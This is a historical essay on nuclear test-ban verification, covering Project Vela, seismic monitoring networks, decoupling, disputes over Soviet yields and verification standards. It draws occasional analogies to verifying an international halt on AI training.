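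The Department of Defense started the programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959 and gave the money to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). Vela Uniform covered underground explosions, and other parts of the project developed satellites to watch for explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Spending on Vela Uniform rose from $10 million in its first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million a year in the next (Bates, *Vela Uniform*, 1961). That made it the country's largest earth sciences project. Its stated goal was to improve detection and identification markedly within two years.

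The $66 million figure describes the pace of spending at one moment, and it covers experimental explosions and prototype stations as well as research. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts all spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, including the cost of building and running large groups of instruments. That is about $20 million a year, close to what the Berkner panel had asked for. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since the mid-1960s, so the $202 million would be around $2 billion today.

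After 1970 the budget shrank. The National Research Council gives these figures for ARPA's seismic research, not adjusted for inflation:

| Year | Budget ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 |
| 1971 | 20 |
| 1973 | 12 |
| 1975 | 9 |
| 1977 | 11 |
| 1979 | 8 |
| 1982 | 18 |
| 1984 | 14 |
| 1987 | 16 |

The budget probably fell partly because the expensive construction work had ended. Still, it reached its lowest point in 1979, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive ban. Active negotiations may not bring steady funding for AI verification either.

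ARPA gave universities around $6 million a year until 1983. In 1990 Congress moved money into a separate Air Force programme for university research, but the programme's budget was in doubt every year, and many leading seismologists stayed out of it. The Department of Defense handed responsibility for this research to the Department of Energy in 1994, just as negotiations on the 1996 treaty were starting (Jih 2024, *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*).

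### What the money bought

Before Vela, seismologists worked at a few tens of institutions around the world, mostly from paper records that outsiders rarely saw. Vela paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations all recorded in the same format, so researchers could compare records of the same earthquake or explosion from around the world. Geologists also used the records as evidence for plate tectonics.

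Some results came quickly enough to affect the negotiations. The Americans had extrapolated the number of Soviet earthquakes from records made in 1932 and 1936. With better data, they cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. In August 1962 the American and British delegates told the Soviet Union that they would ask for fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 a year they had wanted. Researchers also found that putting a seismometer in a deep borehole made signals five to ten times clearer against the background noise.

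Other results exposed unexpected problems. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device, Gnome, in salt beneath New Mexico. Its signals were larger than those from a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada, which gave the Americans their first clear sign that the relation between magnitude and yield varies from place to place. Because waves also travelled at different speeds in different regions, analysts placed Gnome about 130 km underground, when its real depth was 350 metres. Under rules that the Soviet Union had proposed, the estimated depth would have ruled out an inspection.

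Longshot was an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) notes that the yield formula for Nevada put it at 300 kilotons. So by the mid-1960s American seismologists had evidence that they would overestimate Soviet yields if they used the Nevada formula uncorrected.

Experimental nuclear explosions also raised a problem of trust. The Soviet Union wanted safeguards to stop the United States from using the explosions to develop weapons. Its concern was reasonable, since the Department of Defense planned to add studies of weapons effects to some of them. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so the United States postponed Vela's nuclear explosions and went ahead with chemical ones. AI verification research may run into a similar problem if its experiments require training powerful models.

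Vela also paid for arrays of seismometers. The United States built seven small arrays on its own territory to the 1958 specifications. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect a 1-kiloton explosion more than 3,200 km away, but not to reliably identify events much below 5 kilotons. Larger arrays followed, including one in Norway that opened in 1970. The United States paid to build and run it because seismic waves from Soviet tests reached Norway in good condition.

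In 1976 ARPA cut the Norwegian array's size to save money for single stations elsewhere. According to Ringdal and colleagues, who worked there, the cut led the staff to work with American scientists on designing a much smaller array. The new array opened in 1985. It recorded high-frequency waves from events up to 3,000 km away, and other countries copied it.

The money also paid to train researchers. Barth describes how it turned seismology from a small academic field into a large academic, industrial and military one. James Brune, one of the researchers, helped show in 1963 that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. In 1986 he was among the American scientists who set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site.

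Richards and Zavales judged that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability the United States had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network, which nobody built. With the surface-wave method, the standardized stations could identify events worldwide down to magnitude 4.5, although they needed reinforcements in Europe and Asia. This supports the claim that publicly funded research removed much of the doubt about verification.

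However, the research took most of a decade, not two years, and the surface-wave method came too late to help the negotiators of 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that the greatest improvements came after that year's treaty, when seismologists were monitoring underground tests. They learned to recognise a secret test by recording hundreds of unconcealed ones. Researchers preparing to verify an AI halt could record plenty of ordinary training runs, so they might not have to wait for an agreement to gather examples.

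### Intelligence on Soviet weapons

The United States had a second reason to pay for Vela, which was meant to improve its ability to detect and identify foreign nuclear explosions and determine their characteristics. Data on the size of Soviet explosions was useful to American intelligence with or without a treaty. The link was already visible in 1958. The summary of Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article in a CIA journal, called the Geneva experts' conclusions "pregnant with latent purport for intelligence".

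The underground tests that continued after 1963 strengthened this motive. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also made better monitoring one of their four conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty. Some of the money would probably have been available even without any hope of a complete ban. This makes Vela weaker evidence that governments will spend heavily on verification for a treaty that may never come. Intelligence agencies could similarly help fund AI verification, since they want to know what rival states are training.

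But money from that source tends to come with secrecy. The United States classified the constants in its formula for estimating Soviet yields, as van der Vink and Paine point out, so outsiders could dispute the official estimates but not check them.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The quarrel of 1959 had shown that one side's data carried little weight with the other. The next attempt at shared evidence came from Sweden. In July 1973, experts from several countries presented papers on monitoring at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such occasional meetings would not produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments.

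The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its early sessions drew scientists and officials from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, India, Pakistan and both German states (Console, *The GSE Story*, 2025). The group's task was to design a system for exchanging seismic data, and it left governments to judge whether anyone had broken a treaty. That narrow task probably helped the group keep meeting through the worst years of the Cold War.

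The group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely send a short description of every signal, giving its arrival time, size and frequency. It would send the full recording only if another country asked for it. This kept the data small enough for the telex lines of the world's weather services. It also made the system easier to cheat, because a station could misdescribe a signal and nobody would see the original unless they asked.

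Three trials followed, mostly with recordings of natural earthquakes:

- In 1984 the participants exchanged only the short descriptions, mainly over the weather services' lines.
- In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings over faster links. Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 more than 50 countries took part in a trial with a single centre in Arlington. It issued daily bulletins that eventually listed 99,212 events.

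The third trial overlapped with the negotiation of the 1996 treaty, and negotiators based much of the seismic network on the group's work. They modelled the other monitoring networks on the seismic one. By early 2002 the Arlington centre had passed its software to the treaty organisation in Vienna, and several analysts it had trained went on to support the work there.

Console and the Norwegian authors were members of the group and so had reason to stress its importance, but the continuity is easy to check in the network itself. The group spent 18 years on the design before governments began to negotiate the treaty, and its work is probably the best nuclear example of technical work that was ready when politics allowed. The group was also easy for governments to accept, since a state could take part without promising to stop any tests.

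### American stations near the Soviet test site

In the mid-1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 treaty. American analysts applied a correction for the rock at the Soviet test site, but van der Vink and Paine say it was only about half as large as the seismic data suggested it should be. Measurements near the site could help settle the matter.

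On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. Three would be around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, where American scientists would help to set them up, and three around the Nevada Test Site. The American researchers came from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado. Foundations such as MacArthur and Carnegie paid most of the American costs (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The first station was working by 9 July, six weeks after the agreement.

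The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests, so the first instruments recorded background noise, earthquakes and mine blasts. In 1987 the team installed better seismometers in boreholes up to about 100 metres deep. *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the project, reports that the scientists then set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons in each country, and that the stations recorded all of them clearly. The scientists concluded that three stations 200 to 300 km from a test site could reliably record explosions of about 10 tons and locate them to within 3 to 5 km.

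The scientists also measured how strongly the rock absorbed seismic waves. Based on these measurements, an explosion at Semipalatinsk should produce waves more than twice as large as an equally powerful one in Nevada, recorded at the same distance. This supported the view that the allegations of Soviet violations came from an inadequate correction for the difference in rock.

The Americans got more access than the Soviets did. In Kazakhstan, the Americans received geological data and chose the sites for their stations, although they could not enter the test site. When Soviet seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 to choose sites for their own stations, the State Department refused to let them into Nevada, so they had to pick the locations from documents. The Nevada stations did not start operating until early 1988.

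According to Amramina and Pilipenko, participants later said that specialists had already known most of the project's findings. Although both work at the institute that represented the Soviet side, they describe the main result as a demonstration to politicians and the public. The project also showed that access was possible. Before 1986, the Soviet Union had no Western monitoring stations near its test sites. By 1989, an American university consortium had four modern stations inside the country, and Hansen (1989) was using their recordings of Soviet tests to improve yield estimates.

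### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments then ran their own experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The official purpose was to try out CORRTEX, an American method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology.

To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. Instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. The engineers calculate the yield from that speed.

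The method depends on knowing the distance between the device and the cable. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also requires the testing country to announce the explosion and let foreigners drill next to it, so it is useless for finding secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine argue that some officials liked this limitation because it drew attention away from a complete ban. Neither was neutral about seismology, since Paine worked for the environmental group behind the Kazakh stations and van der Vink for the university consortium that took up the work.

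According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave the Nevada explosion a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have meant that the United States had violated the treaty. American officials said that the true yield was below the limit. Soviet seismologists, working from distant stations, got 140 kilotons. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves. Two explosions are too few to show which method is better, but they did not support the claim that seismology was clearly worse.

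The experiment also helped with a specific statistical problem. In 1974 American experts said that their seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Part of this error was systematic: nobody in the West knew exactly how the rock at Semipalatinsk affected the waves. A single explosion of known yield at the site reduces that part for every other test there. The rest was random scatter, which shrinks if analysts combine different kinds of waves. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to a factor of K, the combination is accurate to a factor of

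F = K<sup>1/√Z</sup>

Combining two independent methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, including four that a Norwegian seismic array had recorded well. The seismic estimates for all four were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields.

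With these corrections, the case for Soviet violations largely disappeared. Amramina and Pilipenko report that American and Soviet specialists found no violation at Semipalatinsk. Van der Vink and Paine write more cautiously that, with the best correction for the rock, a few Soviet tests still have estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal. Outsiders could not check everything, because the US government refused to publish the yields of the joint Soviet test and five earlier ones, even though Moscow had given permission.

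In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty. These allowed CORRTEX measurements, on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting the test. In September the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The joint experiment and the end of the Cold War both came shortly before this, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

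### The International Monitoring System

Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994 and ended with the treaty of 1996. Its monitoring system is designed to have 321 stations of four kinds:

| Stations | Number | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
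| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean |

Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously, and the other 120 provide it on request. The experts had planned a similar layout for their third trial, with 58 main and 93 auxiliary stations. The total of 170 matches the Geneva plan of 1958, but each land post in that plan was to be an array of about ten seismometers, whereas many of the modern stations are single instruments. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network, which was never built, could have monitored the whole world down to magnitude 3. That is about ten times more sensitive than the United States wanted in 1963.

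The treaty organisation certifies each station once it meets the technical requirements. In 2000 it gave its first certificate to the Norwegian array that ARPA had paid for three decades earlier. Ringdal and colleagues report that by November 2021 it had certified 303 of the 337 facilities, which consist of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. About 96% of the stations were collecting data by late 2025, although the treaty has not entered into force.

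## Evasion and the uncertainty that remained

Even a finished network of monitoring stations will miss some violations. A verification system's residual uncertainty is the range of violations it could still miss when all its parts work as planned. For a test ban, this range depends mainly on the size of the explosion and what the tester does to hide it.

### Decoupling

In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues proposed hiding an underground test by setting off the device in a large cavity, which is probably still the most effective method. An explosion packed tightly in rock melts and crushes the rock around it, sending out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the pressure spreads over the much larger area of the wall. If the cavity is big enough, the wall gives slightly and springs back without lasting damage, and most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of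 the gas inside. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled. Its waves are much smaller than those of a tightly packed explosion, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller they are.

The first trial, Cowboy, came the same year. Scientists set off chemical charges of up to 2,000 pounds in salt, some packed tightly and some in cavities. The packed charges made signals about 120 times as large as those from the charges in cavities.

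A nuclear trial followed in a Mississippi salt dome. The United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton device, Salmon, and in 1966 fired a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, in the cavity Salmon had left. Calculations made just before Sterling predicted a decoupling factor of about 125, according to the National Research Council, but the measured factor was 72, plus or minus 8. The rounded figure of 70 has come up in arguments about evasion ever since.

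Dividing the waves by 70 takes log 70, or about 1.85, off the magnitude. For a 1-kiloton explosion in hard rock this gives

4.45 − 1.85 = 2.6

which is also the magnitude of an undisguised explosion of about 14 tons. The National Academies used a figure of about 2.5 in 1997. On Soviet land, a verifier looking for a muffled 1-kiloton test would have about sixty times as many earthquakes to rule out as one looking for an undisguised test.

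The table below applies the hard-rock formula to other yields. It includes a decoupling factor of 20 as well as Sterling's factor of 70, because chemical explosions in hard rock have shown factors of about 20 to 40.

| Yield | Magnitude if undisguised | Muffled 20 times | Muffled 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 3.45 | 2.15 | 1.6 |
| 500 tons | 4.15 | 2.85 | 2.3 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.15 | 2.6 |
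| 5 kilotons | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.35 |

The last column is hypothetical for the larger yields, because nobody is known to have fully decoupled an explosion bigger than Sterling. The closest attempt was a Soviet one at Azgir in Kazakhstan. In 1971 a 64-kiloton explosion there registered magnitude 6.06 and left a cavity in the salt, and in 1976 the Soviet Union fired a device of 8 to 10 kilotons inside it. The two explosions happened at the same depth, so the slope of the magnitude-yield line should be about 1. Without the cavity, a 9-kiloton explosion should then have registered

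6.06 − log(64/9) ≈ 5.2

The test registered magnitude 4.06, about 1.15 units below what the same explosion would have produced without muffling. That is a decoupling factor of about 14, far short of 70, because the cavity was too small for such a large explosion. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling give a factor of 50 to 65 for this test, so they are a poor guide to what a bigger muffled explosion would do. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test, and news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

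Muffling also weakens high-frequency seismic waves less than low-frequency ones, by a factor of only about 7 to 10 compared with up to 70, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Stations within regional distance can often record the high-frequency waves, which is one reason the United States wanted stations inside the Soviet Union.

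### What a cheater could count on

The Office of Technology Assessment drew different conclusions for different yields:

- Above 10 kilotons, it found no credible way to evade a seismic network.
- Between 1 or 2 kilotons and 10, it thought decoupling feasible in salt, with dedicated effort. Most experts believed that stations inside the Soviet Union, together with strict treaty rules, could monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons. Individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10.
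- Below 1 or 2 kilotons, decoupling became possible in more kinds of rock. A dense network might detect such tests, but there was no convincing evidence that it could identify them.

Later panels were more confident. In 2002 a National Academies committee judged that a tester could not confidently hide an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. In 2012 the National Research Council's seismologists argued that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were "not credible" for the countries that worried the United States. They thought that a country that wanted to avoid detection would not test above 500 tons in hard rock.

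Better stations account for part of the change. The rest of the argument is that a cheater can't be sure how well muffling will work. A verifier has to plan for the best muffling ever achieved, a factor of 70, while a cheater has to plan for muffling that works badly. The National Research Council suggests that a cheater assume a factor of no more than 10 to 20 in hard rock. Where stations can detect an undisguised 15-ton explosion, as they can at Novaya Zemlya, the verifier has to worry about hidden tests of up to about 1,000 tons, but a cautious cheater would stop somewhere between 150 and 300 tons. Further experiments would narrow this gap, though they might reassure the cheater as much as the verifier.

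Seismometers may detect a secret test, but radioactive gas may also leak out, satellites may photograph the work, and somebody may talk. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester has an 80% chance of avoiding each of these four dangers, and that the chances are independent. One test would then stay secret 41% of the time. A country developing a new weapon would probably need more than one test, and three would all stay secret only 7% of the time.

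Other ways of hiding a test have come to look weaker over time. One idea was to fire the device just after a large earthquake. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a Norwegian recording in which a Soviet test of about half a kiloton follows a large Soviet earthquake by about a minute. The earthquake hides the explosion in the ordinary low-frequency record, but the explosion stood out clearly when analysts filtered the record to keep only high frequencies.

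Secret tests in mines were another worry, and in 1995 one author named two Soviet examples. According to the National Research Council, 47 stations recorded the first, a 2.1-kiloton explosion in 1972. A Norwegian array recorded the second, a 0.3-kiloton explosion in Ukraine in 1979, but seismologists published their analysis of it only after a 1992 report in *The New York Times* drew attention to the test.

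People have long cited decoupling as an objection to test bans, but there is very little evidence on it. The National Research Council lists only three relevant nuclear explosions, and the decoupling factor for the third, an American test in 1985, is uncertain. While the United States was still testing, it considered such experiments important enough to fund only at very small yields.

The United States has since returned to the question. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, set off an underground chemical explosion to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an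 imitation of a decoupled test.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

The dispute over the 1974 treaty was about whether some Soviet tests had been larger than 150 kilotons, and the answer depended on which formula one used to estimate their size. Nobody doubted that the explosions had happened, because a 150-kiloton test produces detectable signals all over the world.

Khalturin and colleagues quote one formula for Nevada and another for the hard rock at Semipalatinsk:

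Nevada: m<sub>b</sub> = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 ≈ 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 158 kilotons, which is well within measurement error of a legal test.

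Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath the test site is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid and transmits the waves well. As a result, the two formulas differ by about 0.4 magnitude units near 150 kilotons. If analysts subtract only half of that difference, the Nevada formula still gives about 280 kilotons for the same test, so an official correction that was too small could make a legal test look like a violation.

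Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, blamed the incorrect claims of Soviet cheating on this failure to allow properly for geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban* is harsher and says that the proper methods were in the American scientific literature several years before the treaty was negotiated. The National Academies said more mildly that research was reaching the right answer at about the time of the accusations, and in some cases before them.

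Several kinds of evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was observing the 150-kiloton limit. For the larger Soviet tests up to 1982, seismologists worked out yields from surface waves and used these to correct the formula for estimating yield from P waves. The seven largest tests had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing right up to a limit it was observing.

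By 1988 about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, still had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that when analysts measured American tests the same way, about as many came out above the limit. If a country fires several devices at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates should come out too high. Statistical studies, including one by the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, found the Soviet results consistent with compliance.

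Sceptics' second argument did not depend on geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* cites the factor-of-two error in seismic estimates as a reason to think the treaty could not be verified. The worry is that a 300-kiloton test might pass for a legal one.

A 300-kiloton test might pass as one within a 150-kiloton limit, but not often. If 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, and the errors are random and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a 300-kiloton test would appear to be 150 kilotons or less about one time in 40. The tester could not know in advance which tests would be underestimated, and each further test would add to the risk that one would register as a clear violation.

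More seriously, random error could make honest testers look guilty. On the same assumptions, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed 200 kilotons about 21% of the time. If accuracy improved to a factor of 1.3, which seismologists had already achieved in Nevada, this rate would fall to under 2%.

Using the wrong formula for the rock, by contrast, pushes every estimate in the same direction. Averaging over more tests doesn't correct this error, and more apparent violations make the evidence seem stronger. Research on the rock and calibration at the test site largely removed this error.

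### Accusations of very small tests

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, accused China of secretly testing a device near Lop Nor on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests. This accusation concerned a much smaller signal. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating the 1996 treaty, although it had expressed "concerns" in 2019. American officials have also suspected Russia of very small tests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which takes such tests seriously, cites a 2020 US report that China had often blocked data from its monitoring stations, for up to a year at a time.

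The American case rests partly on a recording of the event from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the test site. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China calls the accusation groundless.

The CTBTO (2026) first replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later it confirmed the two very small events. Yeaw had described a single explosion, but the coordinates the CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 km apart. Locations for such weak events may be quite inaccurate, however.

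Independent analysts have not settled the matter. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal with strong P waves compared with its S waves, as expected from an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake recorded by only one good station can show the same pattern, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in the images and called the public evidence inconclusive. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) adds that the region has many natural earthquakes.

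The magnitude of 2.75 is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. China conducted its known tests at Lop Nor in granite and other rock, not salt. With decoupling factors of 10 to 40, a test of 200 to 800 tons could produce a signal as weak as that of an undisguised 20-ton explosion. That yield is in the range of the "hundreds of tons" that DiNanno mentioned. An ordinary small earthquake could also produce such a signal. The accusation is hard to refute because one would expect a weak signal and unremarkable satellite pictures whether China hid a test well or did not test at all.

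Some of this uncertainty could shrink. Recordings of past tests at a known site may let the network recognise new explosions there as small as a few tons, according to a 2020 study cited by the Arms Control Association. If the treaty were in force, an on-site inspection could look for physical evidence. The 2020 event may stay unresolved, since nobody can now put instruments closer to it. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were discussing China's arsenal in confidence in September 2026, while the United States still doubted China's compliance.

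People also disagree about how much such a test would matter. The National Research Council thought that tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding 2026) argues that tests barely large enough to count as nuclear explosions add little for the United States, Russia or China, since all three can already learn a great deal from permitted experiments. But Paul Robinson, a former head of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, told the Senate that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if others tested up to the limit of detection and it did not.

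### The floor under a complete ban

Research reduced the error in estimates of Soviet yields, and it could still reduce the doubt about how well decoupling works in hard rock, but it cannot reduce the doubt about every possible violation of a ban on all nuclear explosions. The National Academies note that a nuclear explosion can yield less than a few pounds of TNT, and that testers can make such small explosions undetectable by standard methods. Some experiments release the equivalent of a few hundredths of a pound. The hard-rock formula, extrapolated far beyond its data, gives a one-pound explosion a magnitude of about −1.9.

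Better instruments lower the smallest yield that a verifier can detect, but never to zero. For small explosions, each tenfold reduction in the yield a verifier wants to detect also means ruling out about eight times as many earthquakes. When President Clinton decided to seek a zero-yield treaty, he acknowledged that existing systems would not detect very low-yield tests with high confidence, and he promised more research.

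A treaty with a threshold also has violations that nobody can prove. No seismic method can tell a 151-kiloton test from a 149-kiloton one. But the extra two kilotons give the tester very little, and a violation large enough to matter produces a strong signal. A complete ban also forbids tests too small to produce a detectable signal. Similarly, a verifier would have much more to look for under a ban on all AI training than under a ban on very large training runs.

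The abstract of *Seismic verification of underground explosions* therefore calls a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms". This is right if verification must give absolute assurance. The Office of Technology Assessment used a weaker standard, under which a complete ban could be adequately verified if its advantages outweighed the danger from tests too small to identify.

It also outlined a way to approach the floor gradually. The two countries could start by banning tests above 10 kilotons while building a network intended to monitor down to 1 or 2. Once they knew from experience how well the network worked, they could lower the limit to match. The drawback is that the countries could legally keep using small tests to develop weapons in the meantime.

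## How much certainty was enough, and whether science made the treaties possible

No monitoring system can rule out every secret test, so a government has to decide how much doubt it can live with before it signs a treaty. Verification is adequate when the government accepts the doubt that remains. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without a value judgement, because the answer depends on which violations would matter and how much risk is acceptable. One can write its own test, that a treaty's benefits should outweigh the danger from undetected violations, as

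B > q × L

where B is the benefit of the treaty if everyone keeps it, q is the chance that the other side cheats in a way that matters and gets away with it, and L is the loss that would follow. Research on detection mainly lowers q. Someone who thinks that the ban itself is harmful puts B below zero, and then no monitoring system is good enough.

### Adequate, effective and perfect

Allan Krass's *Verification* (1985), a book from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argues that the only standard that has proved workable is detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, rather than catching every violation, however small. Suppose a cheater needs three years to turn secret tests into a deployed weapon, and the other side needs two years to build a countermeasure. The verifier then has one year to detect the tests. Training an AI model may take only a few months,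 so the verifier of an AI halt could have much less time.

Someone also has to decide which violations are significant. Daley, who sketches an agreement on declaring large AI training runs, would have the parties settle this in advance. *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes 2000) collects some evidence on the question for nuclear tests. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate in 1999 that a country would need tests of around 10 kilotons to gain real confidence in a hydrogen bomb, and that a country new to nuclear weapons might want a fission bomb of 5 kilotons. Only about 5% of American tests from 1980 to 1984 had yields below 1 kiloton. The official American goal, to identify hidden explosions of "a few kilotons", roughly fits these figures.

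American officials often assumed that they needed a 90% chance of detecting any violation. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, thought this too strict. A country planning to cheat would want the risk of discovery to be below 30%, and perhaps far below, even for a single test. If each test had an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one in a series of five would be 83%. The draft treaties also had an escape clause, so a country that badly needed to test could withdraw openly instead of risking exposure.

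In the 1960s and 1970s, American policy asked for "adequate" verification and held that small changes in two very large arsenals made little difference. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead, a stricter standard that SIPRI's book links to a belief that even a marginal military advantage was worth having. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the worry behind this standard, which was that if the United States observed a complete ban while the Soviet Union tested in secret, only the Soviets would modernise their weapons.

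A change of standard could reverse a judgment about a treaty without new evidence. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance with SALT, the agreements limiting long-range missiles and bombers. The Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and rejected the agreements.

The table sets what monitoring could do beside what leaders decided.

| Agreement | Monitoring at the time | Dispute over verification | Outcome |
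|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban, sought 1958–63 | Good for tests in the air and sea, poor for small underground tests | Three inspections a year or seven | Treaty of 1963 leaves out underground tests |
| 150-kiloton limit, signed 1974 | Detects every test near the limit; yields uncertain by a factor of about two | Whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit | Both sides observe it from 1976; US ratifies in 1990 |
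| Complete ban, sought 1977–80 | Experts' estimates range from 1 to 10 kilotons, given stations inside the Soviet Union | Whether small or hidden tests would escape | US refuses in 1982 to resume talks |
| Complete ban, signed 1996 | About 1 kiloton worldwide, if nobody hides the test | Hidden tests and very small ones | US Senate rejects it in 1999; not in force |

### Three inspections or seven

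The nuclear powers first stopped testing without any agreed verification. Their 1958 moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty about compliance among the problems that hindered the talks in those years, along with domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's desire to win over world opinion. Western governments also thought an agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties, according to ADST (2016), which publishes the recollections of American diplomats.

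Soviet negotiators thought this was the wrong order. In a speech that SIPRI quotes, their ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the talks to a quarrel over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods.

Dean (1963) explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the American position began as a formula of one inspection for every five events that seismometers had detected but not identified. Soviet scientists had said that their country had no more than 60 unidentified events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the United States set a maximum of 20 inspections, enough for 100 events. The Soviet offer of three inspections had no such basis. According to TIME, Moscow made the offer in August 1960 and withdrew it in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies.

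Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, discussed the number of inspections with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York in late 1962. Kuznetsov wanted two or three. Dean replied that research under Project Vela allowed the United States to come down from 12, but only to about eight or ten. Kuznetsov rejected tying the number to how many events were unidentified. When Dean asked for scientific evidence that distant stations could identify tests, Kuznetsov said that such evidence would only prolong the discussion.

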